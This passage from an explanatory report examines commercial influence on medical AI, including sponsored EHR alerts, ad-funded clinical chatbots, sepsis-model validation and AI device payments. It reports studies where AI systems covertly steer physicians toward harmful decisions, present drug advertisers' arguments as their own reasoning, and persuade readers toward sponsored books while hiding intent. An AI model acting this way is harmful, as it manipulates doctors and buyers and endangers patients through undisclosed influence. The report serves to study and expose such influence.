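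Records for 43 million privately insured people support the same conclusion, although they allow comparisons only between areas. Where more doctors used Practice Fusion, spending on Purdue's products was higher than it would otherwise have been, both during and after the alert, including among people who had never taken them. The association was stronger for patients without a recent diagnosis of chronic pain than for those with one. Since the labels reserve these drugs for severe and lasting pain, much of this extra use was probably overuse.

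It is less certain whether the alert led to addiction. In 2020 and 2021, areas with 1% more Practice Fusion doctors had about 0.48% more Medicare patients in opioid treatment programmes. Medicare began covering these programmes only in 2020, so Li and Zhou could not compare the areas before and after the alert and present the result as a correlation.

Experience with long-acting opioids seems to have protected some doctors from the alert's influence. Practice Fusion had expected the alert to work best on "opioid naive" users. Li and Zhou estimate an increase of about 18% during the alert among doctors who had prescribed no long-acting opioids in 2015, but no effect among those who had written around three such prescriptions. This difference may partly arise because doctors who start at zero can only prescribe more, while heavier prescribers were cutting back. Still, it matches the pattern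 on the Neurontin forms.

State limits on opioid prescribing made little difference to the alert's effect. Publicity may have reduced its lasting effect, which was about 22% in states where people searched Google for "Practice Fusion" less than average in 2020 and 2021, and about 9% in states where they searched more. Li and Zhou take this as a sign that doctors who learned of the manipulation corrected their habits. The evidence is thin, because searches did not noticeably spike when the settlement became public, and many of them may have come from people who wanted to log in to the software.

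Practice Fusion's alert is evidence that commercial influence can change prescribing without lunches, samples or a friendly representative, at least when it looks like neutral advice. The alert is more like an AI adviser that people believe is independent than an openly commercial AI sales agent. It doesn't show how people would respond to a sales agent, because they could know its purpose and discount what it said.

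### Independent review of sponsored alerts

The criminal settlement still allowed sponsored alerts, but it required Practice Fusion to hire an independent oversight organisation, which must review and approve each one before use. The company also had to create a compliance programme to prevent further abuses.

Reviewing alerts in advance has a clear advantage over the rules on sales visits, which depend on a doctor noticing something wrong and complaining. Because an alert has fixed text and criteria, a reviewer can compare it with guidelines and the drug's label, and ask why a treatment is on the menu. A reviewer of the pain alert could have seen that it offered extended-release opioids for patients outside the drugs' labeled use. Unlike a complete ban, review would also allow sponsored alerts that correct real underuse, such as a reminder about a recommended vaccine.

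However, the requirement applied to only one company, and only to its sponsored alerts. It would also be harder to apply to a chatbot. An alert shows the same menu for every patient who meets its criteria, but a chatbot writes a new answer to each question, so there is no finished text to approve. A reviewer would have to ask it many questions under different conditions and look for a pattern in the answers.

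### OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence, a company founded by the entrepreneur Daniel Nadler in 2022, makes a chatbot that answers doctors' medical questions with references to journal articles. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), the company told NBC News that about 650,000 American doctors used the service, and that they consulted it during nearly 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* gives the share as about 65% of US doctors. These are the company's own counts, but the experience of the Mount Sinai health system makes wide use plausible. Its executives learned from the company that a third of their 9,000 doctors were already regular users, according to the Miami Herald.

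OpenEvidence is free to health professionals, who sign up with their government-issued provider number. It is paid for by advertising, much of which comes from drug and medical-device companies. In *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, Stenlund (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $15 billion by October 2026, and that questions are growing about how reliable the service is when doctors use it to decide on treatment.

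*OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence began offering hospitals free integration with their health-record software in December 2026. That would put an advertising-funded company's product inside the same kind of software in which Practice Fusion placed its alert. However, Practice Fusion hid a sponsor's influence over the advice itself, while OpenEvidence is known to sell advertising, and Gizmodo's account contains no evidence that an advertiser has changed an answer.

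Critics object to where the advertisements appear. International Committee of Medical Journal Editors rules say journals should not sell advertisements intended to appear next to an article on the same product. EBSCO, a publisher that sells a competing reference tool for clinicians, cites these rules and argues that some clinical AI tools now do the equivalent. EBSCO has a commercial reason to say so, since subscriptions pay for its own product, but the rule exists because readers may connect a nearby advertisement with independent content. A chatbot makes such placement easy because a doctor's question reveals which condition the doctor is about to treat.

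The evidence for OpenEvidence's accuracy is weaker than its number of users might suggest. Doctors interviewed by NBC said that it sometimes got answers wrong or exaggerated them, particularly for rare conditions and unusual cases. NBC also noted a lack of rigorous studies of its effect on patients. Gizmodo's reporter gave the chatbot deliberately bad notes on a patient with a sudden, severe headache, and it correctly warned of a possible bleed around the brain. But that was a single test on a classic emergency, so it is little evidence of how the chatbot handles the rare cases that worried the doctors.

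In July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) announced that doctors in an independent Stanford–Harvard study had chosen its product over all other AI chatbots combined. This result measures doctors' preference, which can be a poor guide to quality. For example, doctors often rated sales visits highly even when drug representatives left out serious harms.

OpenEvidence's references could in principle protect doctors from errors by letting them check any answer against its source. But most of the doctors NBC interviewed said they followed the links only when an answer surprised them. They would therefore check a wrong answer that looked surprising, but probably not one that favoured a particular drug among several sensible ones.

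Some doctors also worry about lost skills. A doctor in Missouri told NBC that students who relied on OpenEvidence were already worse at separating important information from noise. That is one person's impression, but Li and Zhou cite a six-month study of 19 specialists whose cancer detection worsened after they lost AI assistance. If doctors lose the ability to judge answers, they will also be less able to recognise commercial influence on them.

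### Advertisements inside a model's prompt

An advertisement next to a chatbot's answer can influence the doctor who reads it. If the advertisement's text is also in the prompt, which the language model processes before it answers, the advertisement can influence the answer too. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it intended to introduce advertising into ChatGPT. In May 2026, four doctors, Crossman, Weng and colleagues, warned in *Advertising and large language models* that advertising could reach patients through medical advice they increasingly trust.

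Researchers at Mount Sinai measured how drug advertisements affect language models in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the researchers gave 33 physician-written cases to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model received a case either alone or straight after a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement. The patient's details and the available treatments stayed the same, so any systematic difference in the answers must have come from the advertisement. The researchers collected 258,559 responses.

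The French medical site iamedicale.org reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026) that in the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four drugs for the patient. The advertisement described its product but did not ask the model to recommend it. The models were the versions available in February 2026, and their makers have since released newer ones.

The models chose the promoted drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it, so the advertisement changed the choice in favour of the promoted drug in about one response in eight. Complete reversals, where a model went from never choosing the promoted drug for a case to always choosing it, were rare. They occurred in 4 of the 396 pairings of a model with a case (12 models and 33 cases).

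The models differed greatly.

| Models | Change in choice of the advertised drug |
|---|---|
| Three Gemini models (Google) | More than 20 percentage points |
| OpenAI's models | 3 to 18 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | No clear effect |

Developers can evidently build language models that mostly ignore an advertisement in this situation, so susceptibility to advertising is not a fixed property of these models. The experiment doesn't show which part of their training is responsible.

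The advertisements mostly shifted recommendations among clinically appropriate treatments. They did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. This is reassuring about safety, but it makes the influence harder to detect, because a reviewer who checked each answer against guidelines would find nothing wrong. The shift may still add considerable cost if the promoted drug is an expensive brand and an equally good alternative is cheap.

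The design also leaves out the kind of overuse that mattered most in the opioid case. Because the model in the main experiment must choose one of four drugs, the experiment can show that an advertisement changes which drug the model recommends, but not whether it would lead the model to recommend a drug for a patient who needs none. The quality scores that Carey and colleagues used to study meals could not detect this kind of overuse either.

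When models could explain their choice in their own words, only 29.9% of responses mentioned the advertisement, from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Responses that chose the promoted drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other responses. The models' stated confidence did not change. A doctor reading such an answer would see the company's case for the drug presented as the model's own reasoning, often with no indication of its source.

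These results come from a simulation with a single advertisement in a single question. The researchers did not test OpenEvidence, and the results are not evidence that its advertisements enter its model's prompt. They also did not test whether the altered answers would change prescriptions, costs or patients' health.

Marketing may influence models even when the prompt contains no advertisement. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five leading models favoured familiar brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. Their choices followed brand recognition and online visibility and often differed from what doctors prescribe. In a simulation, these choices substantially raised the cost of medicines. Heavy online promotion of a brand might therefore influence chatbots as a side effect, although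 well-known brands could be visible online for other reasons.

### Whether doctors would notice

Commercial bias in a chatbot may do little harm if the doctor making the final decision has the expertise to resist it. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested whether expertise gives that protection in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. In their study, 225 physicians from 42 countries worked through cases in neurocritical care, their own field, with the help of an AI model. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one that made it steer them towards the correct decision and one that made it steer them towards a harmful one.

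Physicians made the harmful decision 2% of the time with the helpful instructions and 49% of the time with the harmful ones. The share of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision under the harmful instructions, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI, and only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering.

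This experiment used a deliberately harmful model, which is far more extreme than an advertisement, and the physicians were deciding about anonymised cases rather than patients in front of them. The 49% figure therefore doesn't estimate the effect of commercial influence. But a company would usually want physicians to choose its drug from several good ones, not to make a harmful decision, and that subtler influence should be even harder to notice. Consumer experiments such as *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) study the same problem in ordinary purchases.

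So far there is little sign that companies are steering health chatbots in this way. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review of the evidence, found two studies of commercial influence or repeated brand selection in consumer health. Neither showed systematic commercial steering, though two studies are too few to rule it out. The review found clearer signs of bias in other fields. In one study, models recommending AI products ranked their own maker's products about 0.2 places higher than benchmark performance justified. The shift is small, but it directly concerns the sale of AI systems and could affect many buyers who ask a chatbot which one to choose.

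The Mount Sinai researchers propose that developers and health systems test their models with and without promotional material and compare the answers. They also recommend telling users when a model's input has included an advertisement, and keeping promotional material separate from clinical advice. Comparing answers would serve the same purpose for a chatbot as advance review does for a fixed alert, and it can detect a bias that no single answer reveals. Someone other than the seller would need to run the tests, with access to the system as doctors use it. The tests would also need repeating for as long as the product was in use, because a developer could later change the model or the advertisements.

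## Medical AI adopted ahead of its evidence: the Epic sepsis model and payments by device makers

Practice Fusion let a sponsor bias its alert, but hospitals can also overuse software that no sponsor has biased if they rely on it before anyone outside the company that makes it has tested it. Hundreds of US hospitals did this with a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early treatment saves lives, so a reliable warning a few hours ahead would be valuable.

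Epic Systems, a large maker of electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model calculates a risk score every 15 minutes from data in the patient's record. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using it, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database. The same article quotes researchers who warned that companies were selling such models based on confidential documents that no outside expert had reviewed.

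### The test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the first large external validation of Epic's model, meaning a test by people other than the maker on data the model was not built on. It compared the model's scores for 27,697 patients in the University of Michigan's health system with what later happened to them. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

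The researchers' main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

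If the model had raised an alert at a score of six or more, it would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so about seven out of eight flagged stays would have been false alarms. The model would have missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Most of the patients it correctly flagged received antibiotics in time anyway. Only 183 did not, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

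That could still be worthwhile. If a nurse needed ten minutes to check each flagged patient, finding one such case would take a little over six hours, and roughly one in ten hospital patients with sepsis dies. But the benefit disappears if staff stop checking after dozens of false alarms. The researchers showed that the model predicted poorly at Michigan, but they did not measure deaths, so they could not tell whether using it helped or harmed patients.

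### Why Epic's own figures were higher

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, accepted Epic's analysis but objected to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. Doctors don't always bill for sepsis treatment when the first signs appear. Singh told Stat News that the model was essentially trying to predict what physicians were already doing, a remark Tech Brew (2021) repeated.

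The model's inputs made this worse because they included antibiotics, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered treatment could raise the patient's score. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later analysis of 77,000 adults in hospital. The model appeared accurate if researchers counted predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, but by then their doctors already suspected it.

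Epic's measure of accuracy has the same weakness as the surrogate endpoints that Brody and Light describe in drug marketing. It correctly measured how well the model predicted a stand-in, a bill for sepsis, but hospitals wanted a warning before a doctor had noticed anything. A buyer who repeated Epic's calculation with Epic's definition of sepsis would have found no mistake.

Epic replied to the Michigan study that the researchers' scenario lacked "the required validation, analysis, and tuning that organizations need to do". Epic was making the buyer responsible for testing. Its reply is only a partial answer, because the first version of the model gave fixed weights to its inputs. A hospital could change the score that triggered an alert, but that only trades missed cases against false alarms and doesn't change the AUC.

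The company also told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health and by 7% at Yale after they began using the model. The quoted figures have no comparison group, and a hospital that installs a sepsis alert may improve its sepsis care in other ways at the same time.

### Free software and grants to hospitals

Many hospitals adopted the model before an outside test. The Michigan researchers, quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, blamed loose federal regulation and the ease of adding the model to software that hospitals already had. Epic also says it doesn't charge for the model. Hospitals can evidently adopt an unproven tool without much persuasion if it is free and already built into their software.

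Money may also have encouraged hospitals to adopt the model. In July 2021, STAT News reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. Epic then confirmed to Becker's Hospital Review that it ran a voluntary "Honor Roll" programme and that members had to use a model for early prediction of sepsis. But Epic said they could use another company's model or one they had built themselves.

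Epic still runs the programme. Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic’s 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* (2026) reports grants of $755,000 to FMOL Health in Louisiana and $418,000 to Temple Health in Philadelphia. Epic awards the grants for adopting its recommended practices and latest features across eight areas, including finance, patient experience and keeping software up to date.

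Epic's grants covered many features, and hospitals could choose their sepsis model, so Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Transparency* goes too far in saying that Epic paid hospitals up to $1 million each to adopt Epic's model. Still, Epic rewarded hospitals for having a sepsis model and offered its own for free, which made its own the easiest way to qualify. Nobody has measured how many hospitals would have adopted Epic's model without the grants.

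### How the model has performed since

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients. It is designed to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international definition based on signs of infection and failing organs. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Epic said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. But Sepsis-3 was published in 2016, two years before Epic released that model.

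Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version at four US health systems while the first version ran silently on the same patients. The new version did better at every site. This time the outside researchers broadly confirmed Epic's figures, finding an AUC close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that the company had reported from its own tests.

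The comparison may overstate the new version's performance. Its alerts were live, and a doctor who responds to an alert by ordering cultures and antibiotics makes the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis. The researchers found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests the distortion was small. They also had to exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

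Two Boston health systems ran the second version silently, so no alert could affect the results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluates it at Mass General Brigham after training on local records. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates it as supplied at Tufts Medicine.

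| Test | Version | Stays or visits | AUC | Flagged stays or visits that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | First | 38,455 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | First | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 | 7%–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | Second, tuned locally | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 13%–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | Second, trained locally | 198,494 | 0.89 | 11% |
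| Tufts Medicine, 2024 | Second, as supplied | 31,951 | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The percentages in the last column depend on how many cases a hospital wants to catch. Mass General Brigham's 11% is for catching 82% of cases, while the four-system figures are for catching 60%. Sepsis may also have been harder to predict at Michigan, since the second version had its lowest AUC there too.

The model's AUC of 0.86 is good, but the model still raises many false alarms because sepsis is uncommon. Of every 1,000 stays at Tufts, about 33 involved sepsis. The model caught 62% of these, or about 20. It also wrongly flagged 12.4% of the other 967, or about 120. Staff would see about six false alarms for every correct one. A buyer who hears only the AUC could easily think the model is right 86% of the time.

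Many hospitals were slow to move to the better version. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the second version, while more than 100 still used the first. Harris Health, a public system in Houston, switched on the first version in December 2022, about 18 months after the Michigan study appeared and a month after Epic released the replacement. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 emergency visits there in 2023. The alert gave warning within the six hours before sepsis in only 14.7% of cases. When a patient had both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis half the time.

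So an unfavourable outside test helped improve the product, but hospitals did not quickly stop using the version that had failed. Similarly, doctors kept prescribing gabapentin off-label after its marketing campaign, though here hospitals had a better replacement from the same company.

### What official clearance tells a buyer

Many medical AI tools never go through the FDA, though a hospital might expect the agency to have tested them. According to Ethics Unwrapped, the FDA first cleared an AI tool for detecting sepsis in 2024, and that tool came from a company other than Epic.

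By July 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them through a route called 510(k). This route requires a company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Bergman, Patel and Shah, 2025) points out that the predicate often contains no AI and may have had a different task. Shah adds in an interview with Penn LDI that predicates often have little or no trial evidence of their own.

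This can leave the buyer not knowing how well the product works. Suppose a company sells software that marks possible bleeding on brain scans, and its predicate is an older program that only sharpened the images. From the clearance, a hospital would learn that the FDA considered the two sufficiently alike. It wouldn't necessarily learn how often the new software misses a bleed, or whether it works as well on the hospital's own scanners and patients. Doctors who heard about off-label uses of Neurontin before the trials were published had a similar problem.

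Requiring a full trial of every device would delay useful products and could discourage companies from improving old ones, as Epic did. Bergman and colleagues instead suggest that the FDA require better-matched predicates and more representative patients in trials. They think hospitals that can't test products themselves may depend on the seller and on enthusiastic doctors until they have better evidence, but that small hospitals might instead become wary and buy less.

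### Payments to doctors for AI devices

If hospitals do depend on enthusiastic doctors, it matters who pays those doctors. Bergman and colleagues matched the FDA's list of AI devices with Open Payments and found that companies gave 46,315 clinicians $59.3 million in connection with AI devices from 2017 to 2023, excluding research funding. The yearly total rose from $5.3 million to $14.5 million, but in 2023 it was still only about 1% of all such payments by device makers.

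As with drugs, most recipients (about 96.9%) got food and drink, and the median payment to a cardiologist was $21. A minority received far more, which raised the average to roughly $1,280 per clinician over the seven years. Payments were concentrated in specialties that rely on imaging and electronics. Three-quarters of Medicare's cardiac electrophysiologists, who treat heart rhythm problems, received at least one payment, and one company, Biosense Webster, supplied 82.5% of the money in that field.

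After adjustment for other features, hospitals with at least 400 beds were 76% more likely than those with fewer than 100 to have a doctor who had received a payment, and teaching hospitals were 34% more likely than other hospitals. Part of the difference by size arises because the researchers counted a hospital if even one of its doctors had received a payment, and a hospital with more doctors is more likely to have at least one who did.

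In a *JAMA* research letter, also from 2025, David-Dan Nguyen and colleagues counted $120.2 million for the same seven years, about twice as much, according to Psychiatric News' *Physician Payments by Companies With AI-Powered Medical Devices Increasing*. Nearly all of the difference comes from research funding, which Bergman and colleagues left out of their headline figure and estimated separately.

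| | Bergman and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General payments, such as meals and consulting fees | $59.3 million | $61.1 million |
| Research payments | About $60 million, reported separately | $59.1 million |
| Headline total | $59.3 million | $120.2 million |
| Individuals paid | 46,315 | 53,137 |
| Matches found | 95 of 390 companies | 79 of 846 devices |

The two studies therefore agree closely. Their small differences probably come from how each team matched product names across two databases that were not designed to be linked. AuntMinnie's *AI industry paid $39.7M for radiology devices between 2017 and 2023* gives a third figure, $179 million, but counts the research money twice.

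The researchers disagree about why more than 90% of the devices on the list have no recorded payment. Nguyen thinks many of their makers paid clinicians but did not have to report it because of gaps in the disclosure law. Bergman and colleagues think most of the makers paid nothing. If Nguyen is right, the true total could be much larger than either team found.

Neither study shows that payments caused anyone to adopt an AI device, since neither team had data on which devices doctors used. Shah told Penn LDI that it is unknown how these relationships affect use. Large teaching hospitals already use more AI, so companies may be spending money where their customers are. Some payments may also cover training or product design work that doctors can't easily get elsewhere.

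The Medicare studies found that small payments change prescribing slightly, and earlier research cited by Bergman and colleagues linked payments to doctors' choice of implants. It is reasonable to expect that payments also have some effect on doctors' use of AI devices. But researchers can't yet repeat the Medicare method, because it relied on a monthly record of what each doctor prescribed. Insurers seldom pay for an AI device as a separate item, so most uses leave no such record.

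The influence may also work differently because the doctor often isn't the buyer. In *As medical AI use grows, industry payments to providers remain opaque* (Palmer, 2025), Genevieve Kanter, a co-author of the *JAMA* letter, says that hospital technology committees decide which of these products to adopt. A doctor paid by a device maker might sit on the committee or lobby it, but a meal can't lead directly to a purchase the way it can lead to a prescription.

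These payment studies also leave out some of the most widely used medical AI. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals that use Epic's records system have adopted ambient AI, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The FDA generally doesn't review such tools, so they don't appear on its list of devices.

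### Is AI easier to test than a drug?

In one respect, a hospital can test a predictive model much more easily than a drug. It can store the model's scores without showing them to staff, then check which patients became ill. This exposes no patient to the model's mistakes, and every patient provides a result. A drug trial has to give people the drug, and it needs a comparison group because nobody can observe how a treated patient would have fared without treatment.

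Drug marketing is a plausible guide to AI partly because buyers know little about what they are buying. That would largely stop being true if all buyers tested products this way, but Wong, Currey and colleagues cite research that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without any internal validation. The published tests suggest several reasons why hospitals skip this step.

The work is considerable. Before its silent test, Mass General Brigham matched each of the model's inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 visits. It then collected scores for five and a half months and checked a sample of patient records by hand to confirm that its software identified sepsis correctly. Some hospitals interviewed by STAT in 2021 saw benefits from Epic's model, but only after working for at least a year to refine it. None of these accounts includes the cost of the work. Most of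 it falls to data specialists and clinicians whom a small hospital may not employ.

A basic check takes less data than full local training. Suppose a small hospital has 5,000 emergency visits and admissions a year, and 3.3% of them, or about 165, involve sepsis. If the model caught 60% of a year's cases, the hospital could be fairly confident that the true rate was between about 52% and 68%. That would be enough to tell a useful model from one that catches a third of cases, as the first version did at Michigan. The same hospital would need 50 years to collect as many visits as Mass General Brigham used for training.

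Test results also depend on choices that a seller could exploit. Dutta and colleagues applied three accepted definitions of sepsis to the same patients and scores, and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Tuttle and colleagues got an AUC of 0.86 when they compared the highest scores of patients who developed sepsis with the highest scores of those who didn't, but only 0.62 when they checked, hour by hour, whether a high score meant that sepsis would follow within eight hours. The hourly measure is closer to what staff experience, and it gave 24 false alerts for every true one.

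Some of that drop may come from using the model without local tuning. Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 with tuned models when they examined individual predictions for the next 12 hours, though their method was not identical. Still, a company could truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.86 to a hospital where most alerts would be false.

Results from one hospital don't transfer reliably to another either. Michigan had to set the second version's alert at a score of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. Small hospitals therefore can't just copy a large hospital's settings, but they could share the work of testing. Bergman and colleagues propose publicly supported centres to help smaller and rural hospitals evaluate AI products, modelled on those that once helped them adopt electronic records.

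A silent test measures only whether the predictions are accurate. To find out whether the alerts save lives, a hospital must compare patients whose doctors see the alerts with similar patients whose doctors don't, which is the same difficulty that drug testing involves. None of the tests in the table measured whether the alerts save lives. An AI's accuracy is therefore easier to test than a drug's effects, but its benefit to patients may be no easier to test.

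### The Texas settlement over claimed error rates

Accuracy is harder to test when the software writes text. Hospitals can check a sepsis prediction against what happened to the patient, but to find mistakes in a written summary, someone has to compare it with the patient's record. Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. That figure might have made such checks seem unnecessary to buyers. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Pieces intended doctors and other medical staff to rely on its products when treating patients.

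A hospital could hardly have confirmed that figure. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, it would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes per summary. Disproving a badly wrong figure would take much less time. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a hospital that spent about 250 hours checking 3,000 summaries would have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe error. The result would still depend on who decided which errors were severe.

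Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated Pieces when at least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data in real time. His office concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' safety. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the office alleged the claims may have violated the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The case ended in 2024 with a voluntary agreement, so no court ruled on the allegations. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that Pieces disputed the attorney general's account of the agreement.

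Pieces paid nothing but accepted stricter requirements for its future marketing. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* concludes that states can act against such claims without passing new laws on AI. These terms are a weak deterrent compared with the $430 million that Warner-Lambert paid over Neurontin or the $145 million that Practice Fusion paid over its alert. But those companies admitted crimes, while the evidence against Pieces was never tested in court.

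The attorney general's announcement gave no corrected error rate, so hospitals learned to doubt the company's figure but still didn't know the real one. A similar case over Epic's sepsis model would have been harder to bring, because Epic's figures were correct under its own definition. Rules against false claims would help buyers more if companies also had to publish how they defined an error, which patients or documents they tested, and how many alerts or summaries staff would have to check.

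## Experiments with AI agents told to sell

The companies in the medical AI cases put their claims in fact sheets and advertisements, which are the same for every buyer. An AI sales agent can ask what a buyer wants and answer each doubt as it comes up. Researchers have told AI models to promote books, charities, political views and quiz answers, and measured how many people chose or accepted what the models promoted. These experiments had none of the lunches, samples or long personal relationships of drug marketing, so the results show what conversation can do without them.

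### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

The experiment closest to everyday selling is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University. In early 2026 they asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or the Chinese models DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

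Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five books that best matched the reader's request. The researchers' software marked one of the five as sponsored at random. On the search page, two of every ten results were sponsored. A reader unaffected by the promotion would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| What readers used | Readers | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
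|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format itself made little difference, since the gap between the search page and the neutral chatbot could be due to chance. The instruction to persuade more than doubled the share of readers who chose a sponsored book. The five models, which included a Claude model, did not differ clearly. Other Claude models had mostly ignored drug advertisements in the Mount Sinai experiment, so a model that ignores an advertisement may still follow an instruction to sell.

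The researchers asked readers afterwards whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the books each reader named that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of readers noticed bias in the chatbot told to persuade, but 80% of the books those readers named were sponsored. Most readers failed to identify the promoted books because they didn't suspect promotion.

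After choosing, readers could swap their book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction, but a simpler explanation is that readers lost little by taking the sponsored book. The software picked sponsored books at random, so they suited readers about as well as the other four on average. When the researchers revealed the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points among readers who had talked to a persuasive chatbot, and by about one point among those who had used the search page.

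Most readers also gave up their book for a dollar, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40, so they probably cared little about which book they chose. People who spend their own money on something important may be harder to steer. The experiment covered one kind of product in one shopping session, and several of the companies whose models were tested have since released newer models. But the promoted products were chosen at random, and a real advertiser could do better by matching them to the customers most likely to want them.

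Chatbots can favour a product even when they haven't been told to sell it. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries described the products more positively than the reviewers had.

### Labels, concealment and training

The labels and the warning lowered the share of readers who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the size of the groups, the true reduction could be as large as about 12 points, but even then far more readers would choose a sponsored book with the chatbot than with the search page. The researchers ran the labelled version about three weeks after the unlabelled one, so they did not randomly assign readers between the two.

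Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers saw the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it with the chatbot's arguments. A label beside a search result covers the whole advertisement, but in a conversation the chatbot also persuades through what it writes about every other product. They propose stronger measures, such as independently auditing the chatbot's instructions and separating product recommendations from promotion.

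The chatbot was less effective when it hid its intent to sell, because it had to tone down its pitch. It still led 40.7% of readers to a sponsored book, and only 14.6% noticed any bias. A company that feared complaints might accept fewer sales so that fewer customers notice the bias.

Training buyers may work better than labelling products. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played a language model going through its training, and then an AI tried to persuade them in three scenarios, including a donation request and a hotel recommendation. This exercise reduced the odds that the AI succeeded by 42%. If half of untrained people gave in, about 37% of trained people would. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

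### Praise for one book and caveats for the rest

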